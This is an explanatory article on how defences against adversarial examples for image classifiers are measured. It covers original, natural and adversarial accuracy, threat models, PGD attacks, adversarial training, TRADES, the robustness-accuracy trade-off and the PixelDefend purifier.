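# Original, natural and adversarial accuracy: how defences against adversarial examples are measured and compared

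## What original, natural and adversarial accuracy measure

Original, natural and adversarial accuracy measure a classifier and the defence added to it against deliberately altered inputs. A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For example, a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, gives each picture one of ten labels, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers in this field are neural networks, whose output depends on many parameters that training adjusts to fit labelled examples.

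An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a classifier mislabels it. In photographs the alteration is often too small for a person to notice. Such alterations can greatly reduce accuracy. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network labelled 99.2% of the test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple one-step attack.

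A defence is any change to the system meant to keep its labels correct under attack. The two families that matter here are adversarial training and purification. Adversarial training retrains the classifier. At each step, the training program makes adversarial examples against the current classifier, then adjusts the parameters so that the classifier labels them correctly. Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a program that transforms each input before the classifier receives it. This purifier is usually a generative model, which is trained to produce realistic images. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, add random noise to the image and then run a diffusion model, which removes noise step by step, to recover a clean image. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ZeroPur*, purify without a generative model, using only a blurring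 filter and the classifier itself to adjust the image.

Adversarial training and purification have different drawbacks. Adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, and it typically protects only against the kinds of attack included in the training, as Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*. Purification doesn't require access to the classifier's training. Khalili, Bright and colleagues (2024), in *LightPure*, recommend it for cars, drones and robots for that reason, since their networks are often proprietary. But a purifier has to run on every input, which takes time, because nobody can tell beforehand which inputs an attacker has altered. It therefore also changes ordinary pictures that the classifier would have labelled correctly, and the classifier then mislabels some of them.

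### The formulas

Take n test inputs x₁, …, xₙ with correct labels y₁, …, yₙ. Let f be the classifier and g the purifier, so that the defended system returns f(g(x)). The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Original accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets right without the defence:

$$A_{\text{orig}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

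Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the system gets right with the defence running:

$$A_{\text{nat}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(g(x_i)) = y_i]$$

Adversarial accuracy depends on a particular attack a, which turns each input xᵢ into an altered input a(xᵢ):

$$A_{\text{adv}}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(g(a(x_i))) = y_i]$$

The attack has to obey a limit. Write S for the set of perturbations δ that the attacker may add to an input; every a(xᵢ) then has the form xᵢ + δ with δ in S. Robust accuracy is what remains when each input meets the worst perturbation in S:

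$$A_{\text{rob}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\delta \in S} \mathbf{1}[f(g(x_i + \delta)) = y_i]$$

With adversarial training there is no g, and the retrained network f′(x) replaces f(g(x)). Original accuracy then comes from a separate network, normally one with the same architecture and ordinary training. The choice of this network affects the comparison. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in several ways, and it reached 83.80% without augmentation of the training pictures and 93.10% with random crops and flips. The drop from original to natural accuracy therefore looks about nine points smaller when a defence is compared with the weaker baseline.

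Defenders want to know robust accuracy, but they usually can't compute it. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that for the usual sets S the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method stays practical as the problem grows. Researchers instead run an attack, which can overestimate robust accuracy but never underestimate it. For any one input, the minimum over S is no larger than the value at the δ that the attack found, and averaging over the inputs preserves the inequality, so A_rob ≤ A_adv(a) for every attack a that stays within S. A successful attack shows that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed attack doesn't show that it is, because a perturbation the attack did not try might still succeed. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that stronger attacks therefore give lower figures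 and tighter bounds.

Robust accuracy cannot exceed natural accuracy, since the set S of allowed perturbations includes the perturbation of size zero. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) gives the same relation for errors, stating that robust error is never below natural error and that the two are equal when the attacker may change nothing. A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof. Certified accuracy provides such a bound by counting only the inputs that the system classifies correctly and for which someone has proved that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the label.

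All this assumes a deterministic system, which always returns the same label for the same input. The purifier of Nie and colleagues draws fresh noise on each run, so the same altered image may be classified correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. It is then natural to bound the probability of a correct answer, but accuracy measured in a single run can fall below that probability by chance. A tester who runs the defence ten times on each image and counts the image as wrong if any run fails will also get a lower figure than one who runs it once.

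### Threat models

The set S is one part of the threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They say researchers should state one even if they have no real attacker in mind. Without it, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck.

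Most attacks are untargeted, meaning that the adversary wants any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the adversary wants one particular wrong label. Targeted attacks are harder in principle, but in some applications they are the only ones that matter. For example, the maker of a malware detector worries about malicious programs that pass as benign, and hardly about benign programs flagged as malicious.

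For images, capability usually means a norm, which measures the size of a perturbation, and a budget ε, which limits that size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ0 norm is how many numbers changed. The most common setting for CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A digital colour image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and programs usually divide them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change each number by up to 8 levels, so a red value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, and the attacker may change all of them at once.

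Budgets in different norms do not convert into one another. Nie and colleagues also test with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker change a single number by about 127 levels, or every number in a CIFAR-10 picture by a little over 2 levels. Neither norm's budget allows every change that the other allows, so accuracy under one gives no bound on accuracy under the other. The scale of ε also needs checking. Mądry and colleagues write ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, counting in levels, but ε = 0.3 for MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is more than 76 levels.

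A budget is useful only if the changes it allows leave the true label intact. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey, and no classifier can then beat guessing. Mądry and colleagues use this to dismiss an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. A less obvious problem is that attacks compute fractional pixel values, while ordinary image files store whole numbers, so rounding can undo an attack. Dai and colleagues tested this with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that serves as a common test. About 38% of its adversarial examples stopped working when they converted the pictures back to ordinary RGB values. An attack that rounds while it searches would presumably lose fewer examples.

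Real attackers do not measure their changes in norms, and Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-based threat models are a poor match for actual threats. They defend these models by arguing that a system which fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. However, a system that withstands the small changes may still fail against realistic ones.

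Attacks are classified by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the parameters. A black-box attacker knows nothing of the internals, but may be able to submit inputs and see the labels. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. For purifiers, this usually means having the classifier's gradient but knowing nothing about the purifier, which is how Khalili and colleagues use the term. *Language Guided Adversarial Purification* (2023) calls the same situation "preprocessor blind". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner make finer distinctions in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), separately listing the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm, the training data, the randomness at test time and the right to send queries, any of which a defender might try to keep secret. They would grant every attacker at least the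 architecture, the training algorithm and queries.

Researchers disagree about how much knowledge to assume an attacker has. Khalili and colleagues consider the grey-box case the most realistic for cars and drones, and cite the argument that anyone who could read a device's internal values could cause harm more directly than by altering pictures. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public.

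The formulas support Carlini and colleagues' position when the figure is meant to measure robust accuracy. The minimum over S does not depend on what the attacker knows. That knowledge only affects how close an attack comes to the minimum, so a grey-box result is a looser upper bound on robust accuracy. The argument from mobile devices can still justify a grey-box figure as a forecast of what one kind of attacker would achieve, provided the purifier stays secret.

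### Projected gradient descent

Most of the attacks in this literature are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the input to raise the network's loss while keeping the parameters fixed. The loss is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and training adjusts the parameters to lower it.

1. Start from the original image plus a random perturbation within the budget.
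2. Run the image through the system and compute the loss for the correct label.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each number whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
4. Move each number by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Bring any number that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the budget, and any number outside the valid range back inside it. This is the projection.
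6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a set number of times, then check whether the system labels the result wrongly.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, θ for the parameters and L for the loss:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Liu and colleagues use a step of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Suppose a red value starts at 100 and the random start moves it to 103. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. It stays there until its gradient changes sign. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attack that broke the MNIST network, takes a single step of size ε.

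The tester chooses the number of steps and random starts, and both affect the measured accuracy. Mądry and colleagues attacked one adversarially trained MNIST network at a fixed budget of ε = 0.3. The network got 95.6% of the digits right under FGSM and 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps. With 100 steps the figure was 91.8%. With 20 random starts it was 90.4% at 40 steps and 89.3% at 100. All five percentages are adversarial accuracies of the same network, and they show only that its robust accuracy is no higher than 89.3%. The attacker's knowledge of the network changed the figure about as much. When the researchers ran the 100-step attack with 20 starts on an independently trained copy and passed the resulting digits to the first network, it got 95.7% right.

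A tester who has several attacks should combine their results image by image, counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend this instead of reporting a separate average for each attack. If two attacks each leave 550 of 1,000 images correctly classified, the model may classify only 500 correctly under both, because each attack can succeed on images where the other fails.

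Against a purifier, step 3 needs the gradient of the purifier and classifier together, which may be useless or take too much computation. Attackers then substitute a similar operation that has a usable gradient (backward pass differentiable approximation, BPDA). If the purifier is randomised, they average the gradient over many draws (expectation over transformation, EOT).

### An example with 1,000 images

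Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, so its original accuracy is 95%. After a purifier is added, the system labels 880 of the same images correctly, which gives a natural accuracy of 88%. Under a white-box attack with a stated budget, it labels 500 correctly, so its adversarial accuracy is 50%.

Original accuracy is the baseline. The difference between original and natural accuracy, 7 points, is the price of the defence when nobody attacks. The difference between natural and adversarial accuracy, 38 points, is what the attacker takes from the defended system. The price of 7 points is a net figure, however, and a count of the individual images gives a different picture:

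| | Right with purifier | Wrong with purifier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without purifier | 865 | 85 | 950 |
| Wrong without purifier | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The purifier changed 85 correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 15 mistakes. A user who relied on the old system loses nearly 9% of its correct answers, and the 15 corrections are on other images. From accuracies of 95% and 88% alone, a reader can work out only that the purifier changed between 70 and 120 correct answers to wrong ones. The number is 70 if it corrected no mistakes and 120 if it corrected all 50. Accuracy would also fall by the same 7 points if most of the 85 were in one class, such as trucks.

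Measuring the net accuracy lost to a defence requires both original and natural accuracy. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) says that standard accuracy, its name for natural accuracy, "quantifies any accuracy degradation introduced by the purification process", but it does so only when compared with original accuracy. A natural accuracy of 88% is a good result for a classifier that started at 89% but a poor one for a classifier that started at 99%. The original figure is often hard to find. *RobustBench* (2020), the most widely used public leaderboard of defences, covers robust models and has no undefended baselines. *VanillaBench* (2026), which set out to supply them, found that recent defended models come closer to ordinary ones in accuracy than early ones did, but that the gap is still substantial, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

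An evaluation also needs to measure the undefended classifier's accuracy under the same attack. Without this baseline, the 50% in the example could mean that the defence protected half the images or that the attack was weak. In the MNIST experiment of Mądry and colleagues, ordinary training gave 99.2% accuracy on unaltered digits and 6.4% under FGSM, while adversarial training gave 98.8% and 95.6%. Adversarial training therefore lowered accuracy on unaltered digits by 0.4 points and raised accuracy under FGSM by 89.2 points. The undefended run also tests the attack. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to remove the defence and check that the attack then succeeds, because if it does not, the attack is probably at fault.

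With all four numbers, one can work out when a defence is worth having. Suppose that in the example the attack leaves the undefended classifier with no right answers, as AutoAttack did to the classifier in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, and that all errors are equally harmful. If a share p of all inputs comes from an attacker, the undefended system is right on 0.95(1 − p) of them and the defended one on 0.88(1 − p) + 0.50p. The two are equal at p ≈ 0.12, so if fewer than about one input in eight is an attack, the system gives more right answers without the purifier. In practice, errors are rarely equally harmful, and a single error chosen by an attacker can do more harm than many random ones. Carlini and colleagues likewise say that any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs may be too much where attacks are very rare and the errors they cause do little harm.

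### Names in published papers

The names of these quantities are not standardised, and the same term can refer to different quantities. Nie and colleagues call natural accuracy "standard accuracy", which "measures the performance of the defense method on clean data". Liu and colleagues use "standard accuracy" in the same sense, but their table of the "natural accuracy of victim classifiers" gives the original accuracy, because those classifiers have no defence. *PurSAMERE* (2026), another paper on purification, pairs "clean" with "adversarial accuracies".

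| Work | Unaltered inputs, defence running | Inputs under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | natural | adversarial |
| Nie and colleagues | standard | robust |
| Liu and colleagues | standard | robust |
| *Language Guided Adversarial Purification* | natural | robust |
| *PurSAMERE* | clean | adversarial |

"Robust accuracy" is the most misleading of these names because papers use it for two different quantities. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines it as the share of test images for which no successful perturbation exists, and treats the accuracy measured under an attack as an estimate that can be too high but not too low. Most papers on defences call this measured accuracy "robust accuracy" without warning that it may be too high.

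Once it is clear which accuracy each name refers to, readers can sometimes assemble all three from separate tables. Liu and colleagues report 71.58% original, 52.45% natural and 41.42% adversarial accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the last measured under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. For the larger WideResNet-28-10, the figures are 74.59%, 64.88% and 34.58%. The smaller network's adversarial accuracy is almost 7 points higher, but it loses 19 points on unaltered pictures, compared with 10 for the larger one. The table that compares defences does not show the loss on unaltered pictures.

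The formulas can also reveal a weak attack. Liu and colleagues tested the first half of their method by itself, and with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 it scored 49.56% on unaltered pictures and 58.82% under AutoAttack. An attacker who knew the entire system could have held the score to 49.56% by leaving every picture unchanged. Liu and colleagues describe the attacks as targeting the victim classifiers, so AutoAttack probably made pictures to fool the classifier alone, and the purifier then processed them, which is a grey-box test. The AutoAttack figures for the complete method presumably come from the same procedure, in which case they would not be directly comparable with white-box results.

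## Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and the split between natural and robust error

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that later papers on defences kept using for comparison. It labelled 87.3% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, and 45.8% after a white-box attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They stated the goal of training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

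The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation in S with the highest loss for the current parameters θ. The trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing θ to minimize the average of these worst losses. If the worst loss were close to zero for every picture, no perturbation in S could make the model misclassify one.

The researchers approximated the inner maximum with seven PGD steps of 2 levels each, then adjusted the parameters to lower the loss on the resulting pictures. Danskin's theorem supports this procedure for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because neural networks are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but in practice the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. Training with the one-step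 FGSM instead produced networks that resisted FGSM but had no resistance to PGD.

The method works only if PGD comes close to the true maximum. To check this, the researchers ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several pictures. The runs ended at widely separated perturbations with nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, and later attacks tested this conjecture.

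### One network, several adversarial accuracies

The CIFAR-10 network's adversarial accuracy depended heavily on the attack, even though the budget stayed at 8 levels throughout:

| Attack | Network that supplied the gradients | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | the defended network | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the defended network | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | the defended network | 45.8% |
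| PGD, 7 steps | an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

The network was trained against the 7-step attack, and testing with that attack overstates robust accuracy by 4.2 points compared with 20 steps. Mądry and colleagues give the number of restarts for their MNIST attacks but not for CIFAR-10, so the 45.8% presumably comes from one run per image. They report that other settings did not lower it significantly.

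The last two rows show transfer attacks, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples against a substitute network and uses them on the real one. When the substitute was ordinarily trained, the defended network's accuracy under attack was only 1.3 points below its natural accuracy, so that row alone would make the network seem almost immune.

*Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) lists Mądry's network in two consecutive tables with the same natural accuracy, 87.3%, but with adversarial accuracy of 70.2% in the first and 45.8% in the second. The 70.2% comes from a transfer attack in a 2020 benchmark by Dong and colleagues, and the 45.8% from the white-box attack. Both captions state the same norm and budget. The first table gives the architecture as ResNet-56 and the second as ResNet-18, so a reader could easily take them for two networks.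 Yoon and colleagues used the transfer figure in the first table because the purifiers there had faced attackers who did not know about the purifier. The match is imperfect because those attackers had the exact classifier, whereas a transfer attacker has only a substitute.

The norm can also be miscopied. A survey, *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), correctly lists the same result as an error rate of 54.2% but gives the norm as ℓ2. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 8 levels who spread the change evenly over all 3,072 numbers could move each by about 0.14 of a level, whereas the actual ℓ∞ budget allows each to move by 8 levels.

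### Recovering the original accuracy

Adversarial training replaces the classifier, so original accuracy has to be measured on a second, ordinarily trained network. The main results table often omits this figure, but it sometimes appears elsewhere in the paper. Mądry and colleagues mention it in their discussion of network size, where the widened ResNet reaches 95.2% with ordinary training. Experiments with transfer attacks are another good place to look, because they often need an ordinarily trained network as the substitute. If the paper does not report the figure, a reader can take it from another paper that uses the same architecture and data augmentation, or train the baseline from scratch.

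The three accuracies for Mądry's network are therefore 95.2% original, 87.3% natural and 45.8% adversarial. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 7.9 points. The change looks larger as an error rate, which rose from 4.8% to 12.7%, a factor of more than two and a half. If the undefended network would get nothing right under attack, the defended network gives more right answers overall only when more than about 15% of inputs are attacks.

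### Natural error and boundary error

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues split robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, into natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, for an allowed perturbation to push them across. The gap between natural and adversarial accuracy is therefore equal to the boundary error.

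The derivation only requires counting each input once. An input that is wrong when unaltered is also a robust error, because the attacker can simply leave it alone. Every other robust error starts out right and becomes wrong under some perturbation. For a network f and an input x with label y:

$$\mathbf{1}[\exists\,\delta \in S: f(x+\delta) \neq y] = \mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq y] + \mathbf{1}[f(x) = y \text{ and } \exists\,\delta \in S: f(x+\delta) \neq y]$$

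Averaging over the inputs gives

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

Zhang and colleagues state this for two classes, but the counting is the same for ten.

For Mądry's network, the natural error is 100 − 87.3 = 12.7%. The error under the 20-step attack is 100 − 45.8 = 54.2%, so the boundary error is at least 54.2 − 12.7 = 41.5%. In a test set of 10,000 pictures, the network gets 1,270 wrong before any attack, and the attack makes it misclassify another 4,150. The original accuracy splits the 54.2% further, into 4.8 points that ordinary training would also have left, a net 7.9 points that the defence added, and 41.5 points that the attack added. A stronger attack could raise only the last of these, because the natural error does not depend on the attack.

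The equation holds only if the system is deterministic and the set S contains the perturbation of size zero. A system that draws fresh noise on each run can misclassify a picture in the natural test and classify it correctly in the adversarial one, and the picture then fits neither category. S would lack the zero perturbation if, for example, an attacker had to rotate every picture by at least ten degrees. The network might then misclassify an upright picture but classify it correctly at every allowed angle, so natural error would no longer be part of robust error.

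The subtraction also goes wrong if the tester alters pictures that the system already mislabels and counts any that it then labels correctly. The result is then the share of pictures that change from right to wrong minus the share that change from wrong to right. For the first half of ZeroPur, which scored higher under attack than on unaltered pictures, the subtraction gives −9.26 points, which cannot be a boundary error because it is negative.

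A network with a low boundary error can still be a poor classifier. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained against PGD gave every picture the same label. On a test set with ten equally common classes, such a network has a natural error of 90% and a boundary error of zero.

### TRADES and the exchange rate

Zhang and colleagues turned the decomposition into a training method called TRADES, which gives each kind of error its own term:

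$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\delta \in S} L(f(x), f(x+\delta))\right]$$

Here f(x) is the network's full output, a probability for each class. The first term is the ordinary loss on unaltered pictures. The second compares the outputs for a picture and its altered version, without using the correct label, and pushes the decision boundary away from the training pictures. The weight 1/λ in TRADES controls how much natural error counts against robust error. Mądry's objective has only the loss on altered pictures, so it offers no direct way to adjust this balance.

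The researchers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. They reported accuracies, from which the three errors follow:

| Weight 1/λ | Natural error | Boundary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.69% | 64.78% | 73.47% |
| 0.2 | 10.44% | 51.85% | 62.29% |
| 1 | 12.99% | 42.33% | 55.32% |
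| 2 | 14.78% | 37.00% | 51.78% |
| 5 | 18.28% | 31.08% | 49.36% |

As the weight increased, adversarial accuracy rose by steadily less for each point of natural accuracy lost. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered natural accuracy by 1.75 points and raised adversarial accuracy by more than 11. Raising it from 4 to 5 lowered natural accuracy by 1.18 points and raised adversarial accuracy by 0.39, which is about the size of the variation between runs. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, natural accuracy fell only from 99.41% to 99.16% over the whole range of weights, while adversarial accuracy rose from 91.09% to 95.65%.

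One method can beat another on both natural and adversarial accuracy, even if each method has a trade-off between the two. Zhang and colleagues also trained a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, which reached 95.29% natural accuracy with ordinary training. With a weight of 1, TRADES gave it 88.64% natural and 49.14% adversarial accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry's method. With a weight of 6, TRADES reached 84.92% and 56.61%.

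### Stronger attacks on both networks

Zhang and colleagues also tried four other published attacks on the two TRADES networks, again with a budget of 0.031:

| Attack | Accuracy, weight 1 | Accuracy, weight 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.64% | 84.92% |
| L-BFGS | 84.41% | 81.58% |
| C&W | 84.03% | 81.24% |
| DeepFool | 59.10% | 61.38% |
| MI-FGSM | 51.26% | 57.95% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.14% | 56.61% |
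| PGD, 1,000 steps | 48.90% | 56.43% |

The network with weight 1 looks more robust than the network with weight 6 under the two weakest attacks, but less robust under the other four. An attack that causes few extra errors mostly measures natural accuracy, so it favours the network with higher natural accuracy. A weak attack can therefore reverse the ranking of two networks as well as inflate their robust accuracy.

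In 2020, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and tested both networks with it. The robust accuracy of the TRADES network with weight 6 fell from 56.43% to 53.08%, and that of Mądry's network fell to 44.04%. Croce and Hein reported a drop of 3.00 points for Mądry's network because they started from the 47.04% that Zhang and colleagues had measured. The drop is under 2 points if measured from the 45.8% in the original paper. The copy that Croce and Hein tested had a slightly different natural accuracy, 87.14%, so it may not have been the network behind the 2017 figures.

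| Network, under AutoAttack | Natural error | Boundary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 12.86% | 43.10% | 55.96% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 15.08% | 31.84% | 46.92% |

These losses were small compared with others in the same tests, where eight of the 49 deterministic models lost more than 30 points. TRADES's lead over Mądry's network also hardly changed, falling from 9.4 points to 9.0. The conjecture that PGD comes close to the best gradient-based attack thus held up fairly well for these two networks, but not for many of the others. Croce and Hein attribute the failures of standard PGD to its fixed step size and its usual loss function, whose gradient can vanish when a network is very confident.

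### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

By 2018 several groups had noticed that more robust networks tended to be less accurate. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by how much an attacker had to change a picture to fool them. Based on a curve fitted to the most robust models at each level of accuracy, the ℓ∞ change needed is about 0.046 for a classifier with 60% accuracy and about 0.016 for one with 80%. But a pattern among existing models does not show that the trade-off is unavoidable.

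Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that it is unavoidable for at least one kind of data. In their example the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

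Each weak feature is a normally distributed number whose mean is +η or −η, matching the sign of the label. When η is small, one weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but the average of many is very reliable. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a classifier that takes the sign of their average is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who may change each feature by 2η = 0.06 can flip the sign of every weak feature's mean, and this classifier is then right less than 1% of the time. The attack hardly changes the strong feature, whose value is +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right with probability p, with or without the attack.

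No classifier can have both high natural accuracy and high robust accuracy on this distribution. If p = 0.95, the strong feature is wrong for 5% of inputs. A classifier with 99% natural accuracy errs on only 1% of all inputs, so for at least four fifths of that 5% it follows the weak features rather than the strong one. When an attacker reverses the weak features of an input whose strong feature is right, the result looks exactly like an unaltered input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier therefore chooses the other class at least four times in five. It gets at most a fifth of these inputs right, and they make up 95% of the total, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. The figure is lower if any of the classifier's natural errors fall on other inputs. In general, a classifier with natural accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). More training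 data doesn't raise this limit, because it comes from the distribution itself.

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised natural accuracy when they trained on few examples, especially on MNIST, and lowered it only as the training set grew.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, including Hongyang Zhang, the first author of the TRADES paper, replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). They call data r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. For such data, the rule "choose the class that contains the nearest example" is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to any perturbation smaller than r. This is because the perturbed example is still less than r from its original position, which belongs to its own class, and more than r from every other class.

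Yang and colleagues then measured the separation between classes in real data. The closest two CIFAR-10 training pictures from different classes are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, or about 54 pixel levels, while a budget of 0.031 requires a separation of only 0.062. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the two classes overlap because normal distributions are unbounded. The proof also requires a budget at least as large as the distance between the class means. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off on standard image data comes from current training methods.

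The separation is weaker evidence than it may seem. The ℓ∞ distance between two pictures is the largest difference in any of their 3,072 pixel values, so two unrelated photographs are far apart if even one value differs a lot. Nearly any collection without duplicates would pass the test. The nearest-example rule also assumes having every picture that could belong to each class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements, which cover finite sets of pictures, do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. The theorem shows that a good classifier exists for the benchmark pictures, but not that training can find one that works on new pictures.

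An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of its training pictures correctly under a 10-step PGD attack, but only 43.5% of the test pictures. So the network could fit the training pictures robustly, but its robustness generalised poorly to new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, sometimes improved both natural and adversarial accuracy. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it raised a TRADES network's natural accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and its adversarial accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, it raised the natural accuracy of TRADES with weight 6 from 84.46% to 84.69% and the adversarial accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32%, but natural accuracy was still about 9 points lower than with ordinary training.

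The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Tsipras and colleagues allow that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier may exist for a given benchmark, but they still expect robust training to reduce accuracy if ordinary networks owe part of their accuracy to features that an attacker can reverse. In 2026, VanillaBench found that the gap between defended and ordinary models was smaller than in early work but still substantial. This fits Yang's view that better training can reduce the loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the loss can be eliminated.

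## PixelDefend and other early purifiers under attackers who know the defence

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, presented purification as a new family of defences. They suspected that adversarial examples fool classifiers because such images are improbable, and so unlike anything in the training data. To test this they trained a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each colour value in an image from the values before it, in reading order. The product of these predictions is the probability of the whole image:

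$$p(X) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 pictures systematically had lower probability than the originals, although the PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the classifier. PixelDefend therefore looks for the most probable image X* near the input X:

$$\max_{X^*} p(X^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert X^* - X \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon_{\text{defend}}$$

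An exact search would take too much computation, so the program works through the image one value at a time:

1. Take the next colour value x and allow it to move by at most ε_defend in either direction, within 0 to 255.
2. Compute the PixelCNN's probability for each possible value, given the values already purified.
3. Replace x with the most probable value in the allowed range.

On CIFAR-10 the researchers set ε_defend to 16 levels, twice the usual attack budget. A value of 100 may then change to any value from 84 to 116. If the PixelCNN gives 97 the highest probability in that range, 97 replaces 100, and the PixelCNN uses it to predict the next value. A larger ε_defend removes larger perturbations but also changes unaltered pictures more. A very large one would turn every picture into the same most probable image.

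### The attacker behind PixelDefend's 46%

Song and colleagues tested a 62-layer ResNet and a 16-layer VGG, two standard network designs, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels. Their BIM attack is PGD without the random start, run for ten steps of one level each. The DeepFool and CW attacks search for the smallest successful perturbation.

| Attack | ResNet alone | ResNet with PixelDefend | VGG with PixelDefend |
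|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 85% | 82% |
| FGSM | 15% | 46% | 62% |
| BIM | 0% | 46% | 61% |
| DeepFool | 6% | 80% | 76% |
| CW | 0% | 78% | 79% |

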